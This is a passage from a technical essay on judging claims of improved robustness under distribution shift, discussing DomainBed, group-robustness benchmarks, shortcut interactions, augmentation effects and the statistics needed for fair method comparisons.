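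They compared several methods on the same CLIP transformer over the five DomainBed datasets. For each test image, they measured how closely the pretrained network's features for the image matched its features for the correct label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They discarded the images with the lowest scores, many of which had wrong labels, and those with the highest, which often contained the label as text. They then divided the rest into well-matched and poorly matched images. CLIPood, one of the methods they tested, averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones and uses CLIP's text network during training.

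| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| ERM with weight averaging | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
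| Fine-tuned with test-domain images | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The gaps are far larger here than in DomainBed, and CLIPood is 12.6 points more accurate than ERM. But ERM fine-tuning lowered CLIP's original accuracy by 6.0 points, so almost half of CLIPood's lead comes from preserving accuracy that CLIP already had. Plain weight averaging achieves 8.1 of the 12.6 points. The methods with the largest gains stay close to the pretrained network or average weights, while CORAL, the only method that aligns features between domains, is slightly less accurate than ERM.

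Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's inventors and did not search for new ones. ERM's recommended settings come from work with ResNets, and a lower learning rate might have preserved more of CLIP's features. An ERM baseline that performs worse than the untouched network probably needs more tuning, so the 12.6-point gap is likely too large.

They conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalize. CLIPood's 27.6-point drop from well-matched to poorly matched images supports this, but the model fine-tuned with test-domain images also lost 15.2 points. Part of the drop therefore occurs because poorly matched images are harder even without a change of domain, perhaps because the labelled object is often small. The evidence is clearer on TerraIncognita, where CLIPood reached 19.9% and ERM 16.5% on poorly matched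 images, while the model trained on the test location reached 83.2%.

Teterwak and colleagues also found that having a similar-looking image in the pretraining data predicted success only weakly, much less well than the match between image and label. This is compatible with the rendition experiment because the two tests measure different things. A web collection with millions of drawings can teach a network to handle drawings in general, so a particular sketch doesn't need a near-copy in the training data. Removing nearly all the drawings, as the rendition experiment did, takes that general ability away.

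## Where differences between methods remain

Equal augmentation and compute close a gap when they correct the same errors as the OOD method. Flips, crops and colour jitter change how an image looks, but they leave a duck on its lake and a stop sign next to a car. If a background or nearby object is correlated with the label in training but not in the test set, the misleading cue therefore remains in the augmented images. A method given other information about the cue can then keep its lead.

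### Rare groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers often study this problem on two image datasets. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women than the men. Each combination of a class and an attribute, such as blond men, is a group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

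The groups differ greatly in size. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a bird on the wrong background, and the smallest group has 56 images. CelebA has 22,880 images of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. Since every group appears in training, a method can improve accuracy on the rare ones by giving them more weight, without altering any image.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with GroupDRO and several simpler methods. Group subsampling discards images until every group is the size of the smallest, then runs ERM. Group reweighting draws from all groups equally often, and class reweighting does the same for classes. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data where the examples the first misclassified appear more often. The paper tried 50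 random hyperparameter settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| JTT | no | 85.6% ± 0.2 | 75.6% ± 7.7 |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1% ± 0.7 | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
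| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

GroupDRO leads ERM by 7.2 points on CelebA, about four standard errors, and group subsampling leads by 3.6 points on Waterbirds, about five standard errors. These standard errors don't include the variation from repeating the hyperparameter search, but the leads are larger than almost any in DomainBed. Extra compute can't explain the leads. Group subsampling uses only 224 of the Waterbirds images, and one pass through its training data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for ERM.

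The group labels seem to matter more than the algorithm that uses them. Group subsampling, which is just ERM on balanced data, scores 1.3 points below GroupDRO on CelebA and 2.0 points above it on Waterbirds. JTT, which has to infer which images are rare, has no real lead over ERM on either dataset. The algorithm makes more difference on a dataset of sentence pairs, where GroupDRO leads the next best method by 8.4 points.

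Every method in the table, including ERM, also had its settings chosen using group labels. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets (two image, two text) fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 10.4 for group subsampling. Each drop is larger than GroupDRO's 7.0-point average lead over ERM when group labels were used to choose settings, but GroupDRO still led ERM by 7.7 points after the change.

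*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets from vision, language and healthcare, with more than 10,000 trained models. The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy under some types of shift but not others. Choosing settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well. The paper also found that raising worst-group accuracy can make other important measures worse, so the ranking of methods can depend on the measure used.

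Some recent papers report much larger gaps. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, using unlabelled images from the test domain. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, ERM can have scored at most 72% on Waterbirds and 67% on CelebA if these are relative improvements, or 61% and 51% if they are percentage points. The tuned ERM of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues exceeded all these limits even on its worst group. The new task may be harder, but gaps this large also depend on a low baseline. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that researchers rarely compare methods of this type with the most relevant alternatives.

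More training data can also shrink the gap between methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares IRM and ERM on a version of Colored MNIST with two training-set sizes. IRM reached 72.0% and ERM 69.0% with 500 images, and they reached 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000. With five runs per method, the 3-point lead is about two standard errors and the 1-point lead about 1.5.

Augmentation can be extended to change image backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a procedure where one network finds the object, a second cuts it out, and a third paints four new backgrounds around it. Applying this to all of Waterbirds would mean generating 19,180 images, and a fair comparison should count the compute used to do so. The link between hair colour and sex in CelebA is harder to break this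 way, because the program would have to change the person's apparent sex without changing the hair.

### Two shortcuts in one image

Most real images contain several misleading cues, or shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when a method removes only one of them. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's class in 95% of training images. Both cues are wrong in only 0.25%. The table shows accuracies calculated from their results with a ResNet-50.

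| Method | Ordinary images | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| ERM with Mixup | 98.3% | 85.7% | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| ERM with AugMix | 98.2% | 87.9% | 86.1% | 28.0% |
| ERM with CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
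| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

On images where both shortcuts mislead, ERM reached 28.0% accuracy with AugMix and 10.1% with CutMix, while GroupDRO with labels for both shortcuts reached 75.2%. Generic augmentation does not close this gap. GroupDRO did much worse when it had labels for only one shortcut. With only background labels, its accuracy rose on images where only the background misled, but fell by 17.3 points on images where only the object misled.

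Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on the other. But accuracy can fall in this way even if reliance on the other shortcut stays the same. Suppose the car's shape is the feature $x_1$ from the two-feature example, and the background and object each match the label in 95% of training images. The best classifier adds the evidence from all three. Shape contributes $2x_1$, and the background and object each contribute $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ for or against a class.

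| Test images | Classifier that uses all three cues | Classifier that ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Only background misleads | 84.1% | 99.3% |
| Only object misleads | 84.1% | 31.8% |
| Both mislead | 2.6% | 31.8% |

Both classifiers give the object the same weight of 2.94. When only the object misleads, the correct background cancels its effect in the first classifier, but nothing cancels it in the second. The accuracy of GroupDRO with background labels changed in the same direction as in this calculation in all three rows, so its results can be explained without a stronger reliance on the object. CutMix, by contrast, lowered accuracy both when the background alone misled and when both cues did, which suggests that the network did use the background more.

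Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. A CLIP model lost only 4.4 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points when the watermark was present, so large-scale pretraining reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that misleading correlations also caused errors in large vision-language models. The best model scored 37.9% on the paper's test, though newer models may do better.

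On ImageNet, the evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker. In a separate experiment that retrained only the last layer, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for ERM and by 36 points after augmentation with style transfer or new backgrounds. The validation set has 50 carton images, so the 6-point difference is three images. Across all classes, the watermark's effect changed by about half a point.

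The Last Layer Ensemble, proposed by Li and colleagues, trains a separate last layer for each augmentation and another layer that estimates which of these layers suits an image. Its UrbanCars augmentations swap backgrounds and objects between classes, so on that benchmark the method relies on knowing both shortcuts in advance. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared the ensemble with a single last layer trained on the same augmentations. The two methods still differed, but which one did better depended on the test set. On images with altered texture, the ensemble lost 61.2 points and the single layer lost 66.8. On drawings and other renditions, the ensemble lost 54.9 points and the single layer lost 52.6.

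Researchers still do not know when these interactions occur. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes another method for several shortcuts, leaves the effect of interactions between shortcuts to future work. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that practical image edits cover only some of the shortcuts in real data and that the field has lacked a theory of what covering only some of them achieves.

### Losses in individual classes

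Strong augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops of varying size, averaging 20 runs per setting. As they lowered the smallest allowed crop from the whole image to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on academic gowns fell from 62% to 40%. Accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% when they introduced random crops.

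Whether a cropped image still matches its label can depend on the class. A small patch of fur may be enough to identify an animal, but a patch of black cloth could come from an academic gown or many other clothes. Balestriero and colleagues prove that a network with enough capacity to fit all the augmented images learns a biased function if some of those images no longer match their labels. The variance penalty that augmentation adds to the loss then makes the network ignore information needed to classify images correctly.

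They also tested each class for evidence that augmentation did not improve it. At the 95% confidence level, 4.5% of classes showed such evidence, about as many as chance could produce if augmentation had no effect on any class. The result at the 99% level is more convincing, because 2.6% of classes showed such evidence and chance should produce at most about 1%. With a small vision transformer, only 0.7% did, so the harm depends on the architecture.

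The damage can also carry over to new data. The researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and trained a new last layer on iNaturalist, a collection of photos of living things. Accuracy on one class was 70% without random crops in pretraining and 30% with them. *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) also reports accuracy losses of up to 20% in individual ImageNet classes.

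Average accuracy can hide such losses. A 22-point drop in one class lowers the average by 0.02 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but by about 3 points on a dataset with seven equally large classes. Two methods can therefore have the same average but differ greatly on the class a user cares about. An OOD method with weaker augmentation might avoid the loss, but weaker augmentation could do the same for ERM. Another remedy is to change the augmentation. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that narrows the differences in accuracy between classes.

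### Which approach helps under which shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested whether the best method depends on the distribution shift. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. The methods included different architectures, standard and learned augmentations, pretraining, and domain generalization algorithms such as IRM, CORAL and DANN. Four datasets contain simple objects whose shape, colour or viewing angle can vary separately, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

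For each dataset, the researchers chose one attribute as the label and another that the classifier should ignore. If shape was the label, for example, they could control which colours appeared with each shape. All combinations were equally common in the test set. They tuned each method and ran every setting with five random seeds.

| Shift | Training images | Best overall | Also helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
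| Spurious correlation | The attribute goes along with the label in most images | Learned augmentation | Pretraining, standard augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Some values of the attribute are rare | Pretraining | Learned augmentation, most domain generalization methods, standard augmentation |
| Unseen data shift | Some values of the attribute never appear | Pretraining, standard augmentation | DANN, learned augmentation |

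The learned augmentation uses CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one set into the style of another. Here it changes an image's unwanted attribute, such as colour, and leaves the rest alone. If most hearts are red and most squares are blue, it can produce more blue hearts. This requires a label for the attribute on each training image, just as domain generalization methods require domain labels.

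Wiles and colleagues found larger gains over ERM than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, but mainly from pretraining and augmentation. Domain generalization algorithms sometimes helped, DANN the most, but they were rarely much better than standard augmentation. The methods that did best overall were not best on every dataset. Under unseen data shift, pretraining was best on the datasets of simple objects, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer or a plain fully connected network on iWildCam. With smaller training sets, standard augmentations did poorly.

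An augmentation helped when it imitated an attribute that actually varied. Colour jitter was essential on two of the simple-object datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. Doerrich and colleagues, however, got a large gain from colour jitter on the same tissue slides. The strength of the jitter or the rest of the training recipe may explain the difference. These conflicting results show that it is risky to assume an augmentation will have the same effect in another study.

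### When a method that ties with ERM may still be useful

A method may still be useful if it only matches the score of augmented ERM, because the person who chooses the augmentation may know what will change in the test domain. Style transfer, for example, is an obvious choice for PACS, whose domains are styles. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that training data alone cannot generally identify the stable feature, since two causal models with different stable features can produce the same data. The missing information has to come from another source, such as domain labels, group labels or a person's choice of augmentation. If CORAL ties with augmented ERM, domain labels may have worked as well as human knowledge, which would make CORAL useful to someone who lacks that knowledge.

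This objection applies more strongly to the style-transfer experiments than to DomainBed. DomainBed used generic augmentation that was not designed for the test domain and raised ERM's average only slightly, yet most of the methods it tested still failed to beat ERM.

Another possible defence of a method is that its settings no longer suit the new conditions. On UrbanCars, JTT's results depended heavily on how long its first network trained. With one epoch, JTT lost 8.1 points when only the background was misleading and 13.3 when only the object was. With two epochs, it lost 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively. Li and colleagues explain that ERM relies mostly on the background after one epoch and about equally on both cues after two, so the first network's mistakes reveal different shortcuts.

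However, ERM has to be retuned too. When each method was tuned over 50 settings, JTT did no better than ERM on Waterbirds or CelebA. The objection about retuning applies to the style-transfer study by Borlino and colleagues, but much less to studies that retuned every method.

DomainBed's negative result may also depend on its setting. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides a good test because it adapted DomainBed's code and kept its three repetitions of a 20-trial search. It changed the backbone to a ResNet-18, removed dropout and used slightly different augmentation. CORAL led ERM on OfficeHome by 2.2 points in DomainBed but by only 0.5 in OoD-Bench, where it also trailed ERM by 4.3 points on TerraIncognita. MLDG was about level with ERM in DomainBed but fell 9.5 points behind in OoD-Bench, on average over four datasets.

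Such reversals are a reason to distrust any single ranking, including one that puts a new method first. A researcher who rejects DomainBed's result because of its setting should therefore also test a claimed improvement with more than one backbone and training recipe. A method may still work in some other setting, but objecting to DomainBed's setting is not evidence that it does.

### Benchmarks that cannot reward invariance

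On some benchmarks, good and bad methods might score the same, or ERM might even score higher than a method that works as intended. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which features that do not determine the label can change. Under diversity shift, the test images have features that never appeared in training, such as the lines of a sketch. Under correlation shift, the same features appear in training and test images, but their relation to the label changes, as colour's does in Colored MNIST. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), for example, still uses this distinction.

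They measure the two shifts with

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the training and test distributions, $S$ contains the feature values that appear in only one of them, and $T$ contains those that appear in both. Suppose red and green are equally common, and a colour goes with its usual class in 10% of training images and 90% of test images. The correlation shift is then 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If all test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0. For real images, Ye and colleagues estimate both numbers from the features of a network that learns to tell training images from test images. Its estimates for these two examples were 0.67 and 0.93, so they are only approximate.

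The next table shows OOD accuracy for ERM and eight of the 15 other algorithms tested. PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 mainly have diversity shift, and the other three datasets mainly have correlation shift. NICO contains photos of animals and vehicles in different contexts.

| Method | Four datasets with diversity shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
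| RSC | 71.1% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| SagNet | 70.4% | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| REx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| MMD | 69.7% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| DANN | 69.6% | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% |
| CORAL | 69.5% | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% |
| GroupDRO | 68.9% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that no algorithm consistently beats ERM under both diversity shift and correlation shift. They rank methods by counting the datasets on which each one scores above or below ERM's error bar, which exaggerates some differences. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to 0.0, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points adds 1 to SagNet's ranking score. MMD ranks above ERM on the datasets with diversity shift even though its average is 0.8 percentage points lower. The clearest differences are on Colored MNIST, where IRM leads ERM by 30 percentage points and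 REx leads it by 26, but the researchers used oracle selection on that dataset.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not hurt the performance of models that rely on misleading correlations. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark can avoid this if, in the test domain, the correlation reverses or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

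In the two-feature example, ERM gives equal weight to the stable feature $x_1$ and the unstable feature $x_2$, whose strength $a$ is 1 in training. If $a$ takes another value in the test domain, ERM's accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+a)/\sqrt{2}\big)$.

| $a$ in the test domain | ERM | Invariant predictor | Gap of invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% | −8.0 points |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% | −1.4 |
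| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% | +8.1 |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | +34.1 |

The two are equally accurate at $a = 0.41$, so the misleading feature has to lose almost 60% of its strength before ignoring it improves accuracy. On a benchmark where it loses only half, a perfect invariance method would score below ERM, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

Salaudeen and colleagues show that a suitable benchmark should not have a strong positive relation between ordinary and OOD accuracy, the line described in the previous section. They found this relation in most of the datasets they checked from DomainBed and WILDS. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs, which often show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube can score well on similar data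 but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests building better benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

A positive relation between ordinary and OOD accuracy over a whole test set can also hide subsets of images where the relation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for such subsets and found some that contain more than half of the test images. The size of these subsets is weak evidence on its own because the search selects images that show the pattern, but the researchers also report that the images within a subset are semantically related. An OOD method could improve accuracy on such a subset without changing the average much.

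This objection limits what DomainBed's result shows about invariance, but the result is still useful to someone whose new data resemble these benchmarks. For them, a correlation that still helps in the test domain is worth using, and ERM is a sensible choice. Better-suited benchmarks don't automatically produce a gap either. On CelebA in the OoD-Bench experiment, no method beat ERM by more than 0.3 points, even with oracle selection. RSC's 2.2-point lead on NICO is less than one standard error.

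GroupDRO's 0.3-point lead on CelebA in that experiment is also far below the 7.2 points that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found. The two studies used different versions of the dataset and measured accuracy differently. GroupDRO may also have had less useful information in OoD-Bench, which used DomainBed's version of the method. That version gives more weight to whole domains, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues applied GroupDRO to each combination of hair colour and sex. A domain can contain many blond women and few blond men, so giving it more weight does little to separate hair colour from sex.

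## How to read a claim of improved robustness

A claim of improved robustness is usually a single number, such as "4 points better than ERM". To judge how much of that gain comes from the method, readers need to know what else differed between the two results. The table lists the questions to ask, in order. The last column gives an example from earlier sections of how much each difference can affect the result on its own.

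| Question | Where to look | Possible size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers rerun the baseline, or copy it from an older paper? | table captions and footnotes | 2.9 points between two ERM results on TerraIncognita |
| Did both methods train with the same augmentation? | implementation details | 11.2 points for ERM on Camelyon17 |
| Did both get the same number of trials? | appendix on hyperparameters | 4.5 points between identical methods with 20 trials and one |
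| Did the same rule choose the settings? | evaluation protocol | 1.7 points in ERM's average over five datasets |
| Did both use the same total compute? | step counts and timings | 3.1 points for ERM on DomainNet with three times the steps |
| Did both start from the same weights? | backbone column | about 5 points between a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 |

A method that fails one of these checks may still work. Failing a check means only that something other than the method could have produced the gap.

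### Finding the answers in a paper

Table captions often show whether baseline results were copied from earlier papers. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) states in a caption that its results come from the original papers unless marked, and it uses symbols to mark rows from later comparisons such as DomainBed. It lists ERM at 85.5% on PACS, the same figure as in DomainBed. Copying results saves compute, and if a paper gives the source of each row, readers can look up the augmentation, hyperparameter search and training length used to produce it.

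Even when both methods use the same augmentation, readers should ask whether it imitates the test shift. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tests a classifier on images with changed zoom and brightness. The full training recipe varies zoom and brightness over the same ranges, so good results could mean only that the classifier had been trained on the test conditions. The researchers therefore trained a second version without those variations and based their conclusions about robustness on it.

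The number of tuning trials means little without the range of values tried and the rule for choosing among them. A method gains less from tuning when it uses the same settings everywhere. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) tries four values for each of its two penalty weights, chooses a pair by validation accuracy on PACS, and keeps that pair for all datasets and networks. This leaves little room for a tuning advantage on datasets other than PACS.

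*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* trains every method for the same number of steps, which equalises compute only if each method takes the same time per step. Readers can check this in a table of training times, if the paper has one.

### An invented claim

In this invented example, a paper reports 68.0% OOD accuracy for its method and 64.0% for ERM, a gain of 4.0 points. The method used strong augmentation, 20 trials and a long training run, while the ERM result came from an older paper with none of these. Another group reruns ERM and removes these differences one at a time.

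| Conditions for ERM | ERM | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 64.0% | 68.0% | 4.0 points |
| Same augmentation | 66.0% | 68.0% | 2.0 |
| Same augmentation and tuning | 67.0% | 68.0% | 1.0 |
| Same augmentation, tuning and compute | 67.7% | 68.0% | 0.3 |

Equal augmentation removes 2.0 points of the gap, equal tuning removes 1.0 and equal compute removes 0.7. The remaining 0.3-point gap has a standard error of 0.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.5 points. The method could still be slightly better or worse than ERM, but the data rule out a 4-point advantage under equal conditions.

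The 2.0 points credited to augmentation and the 0.7 credited to compute depend on the order in which the group added them. If the group had started with compute, longer training might have added only 0.2 points, because ERM with weak augmentation soon stops improving. Strong augmentation would then have added 2.5, because it benefits from the longer schedule. With tuning again adding 1.0, ERM would still end at 67.7%, but compute would look far less important.

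The order can also favor the earlier change, because if two changes correct the same errors, the first one added gets most of the credit. Researchers can average each change's contribution over all possible orders, but for three changes there are six orders, and covering them requires ERM results for all eight combinations.

### Testing the method with and without augmentation

The same problem affects the method's own contribution, and a factorial design can measure it. Researchers run every combination of method on or off and augmentation on or off, which gives four accuracies. In $Y_{ma}$, the first index is 1 if the method is on and the second is 1 if the augmentation is on, so $Y_{00}$ is plain ERM. The interaction is

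$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

This is the same interaction that was −4.96 points for DG-MMLD with style transfer on PACS.

A paper that compares its augmented method with an unaugmented baseline reports $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$, which we can divide in two ways:

$$Y_{11}-Y_{00} = (Y_{01}-Y_{00}) + (Y_{11}-Y_{01}) = (Y_{10}-Y_{00}) + (Y_{11}-Y_{10})$$

The first version adds the augmentation before the method, so the method's share is $Y_{11}-Y_{01}$. The second adds the method first, so its share is $Y_{10}-Y_{00}$. These shares differ by the interaction $I$, so the order matters unless $I = 0$.

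In the first step of the invented claim, $Y_{00}$ is 64.0%, $Y_{01}$ is 66.0% and $Y_{11}$ is 68.0%. If the method reached 67.5% without the augmentation, the interaction would be −1.5 points. The method's share of the 4.0-point total gain would then be 2.0 points for someone who will use the augmentation anyway and 3.5 for someone who can't use it.

Researchers should tune each of the four combinations separately. Each further factor doubles the number of combinations, so testing the method together with augmentation, tuning and compute would take 16.

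### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose accuracy varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of $s$ for both methods. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $d$ at the 5% significance level, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power. Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per method:

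$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{d^2} \approx 16\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a half-point gap takes about 63. Detecting the 0.3-point gap in the invented claim would take about 175. With three runs per method, which is common in this field, only gaps of about 2.3 points or more are likely to be detected.

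Averaging over datasets reduces noise. If each of five datasets has a standard deviation of 1 point and their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Three runs per dataset are then nearly enough to detect a 1-point gap in the average, but detecting a half-point gap still takes about 13. An experiment with three repetitions can therefore provide some evidence about a method's average lead, but very little about its lead on one dataset.

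Interactions are harder to detect because they combine the noise of four averages. The standard error is $2s/\sqrt{n}$, so each combination needs $32\,s^2/d^2$ runs. Detecting a 1-point interaction when the standard deviation is 1 point therefore takes 32 runs for each of the four combinations, or 128 in total. Comparing two methods takes 32 runs in total to detect a gap of the same size.

These figures assume that $s$ is known, but an estimate from three runs is very uncertain. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate. A small error bar from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

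### What has to vary between runs

The rule also requires the runs to be independent. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured where the variation between runs comes from. It covered five tasks, including photo classification on CIFAR-10, and varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 runs. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much, on average, as changing the weights. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements.

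When researchers repeat only the final training, all the runs share the luck of one hyperparameter search. If $V$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, 16 such runs are only as precise as four independent ones, and no number of them can be more precise than five independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, even many runs were never much better than two fully independent ones.

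Independent runs take a lot of compute because each requires a new hyperparameter search. In the experiments in "Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks", 100 independent runs took 1,070 hours, while 100 runs that shared one search and varied everything else took 21 hours. Depending on the task, the runs that shared a search gave as much information as between two and 100 independent runs. The paper therefore recommends varying as much as possible, including the data split, the order of images and the augmentation, even if the search can't be repeated. In domain generalization, the test domain is fixed, but researchers can still redraw the split between training and validation images, as DomainBed does.

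Bouthillier and colleagues also propose treating a difference as large enough to matter only if one method beats the other in at least 75% of paired runs and the result is statistically significant. If both methods have independent, normally distributed results with the same standard deviation, 75% corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a method that is 0.3 points better on average would win only 58% of paired runs.

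In simulations, comparing single runs falsely indicated an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none, and missed about 75% of the improvements that met the study's criterion for a meaningful difference. Testing how often one method beat the other over 50 runs reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. The simulations used variation measured on data similar to the training data, and results on a new domain may vary more.

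*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports a similar share of wins for networks trained on phone sensor data. In one of its two test settings, ERM++ had the largest average lead over ERM, 0.8 points. The lead was not significant, and only 52.9% of ERM++ runs across the hyperparameters tried beat plain ERM. A table of averages alone would have made ERM++ look like a clear winner.

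### What a good report contains

A good report plots OOD accuracy against budget, with one curve for ERM and one for the method. Budget can be the number of trials in one plot and training compute in another. If the method is more accurate only at small budgets, it is useful for saving compute or tuning, but it doesn't reach a higher accuracy than ERM does with a larger budget. If it is still more accurate after both curves have flattened, a larger budget for ERM is unlikely to close the gap.

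The report should also state the selection rule and the search ranges. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* gives both, along with the amount of training on each dataset. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) chooses settings and stopping times by accuracy on in-distribution data, even when the final score is worst-group accuracy, explaining that a user would not know the shift in advance.

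That paper also plots accuracy on familiar data against OOD accuracy for each dataset, which helps separate general improvement from robustness to the shift. Its classifiers, which model how the images of each class look, have higher OOD accuracy on CelebA and on a text dataset than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar data. On two other datasets, they follow the same trend as ordinary classifiers and are more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Averaging over datasets would hide this difference.

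Results for each dataset and test domain should come with a measure of spread and an explanation of what varied between runs. Doerrich and colleagues report averages of three runs without any spread, so readers can't calculate a standard error for their colour-matching method's lead.

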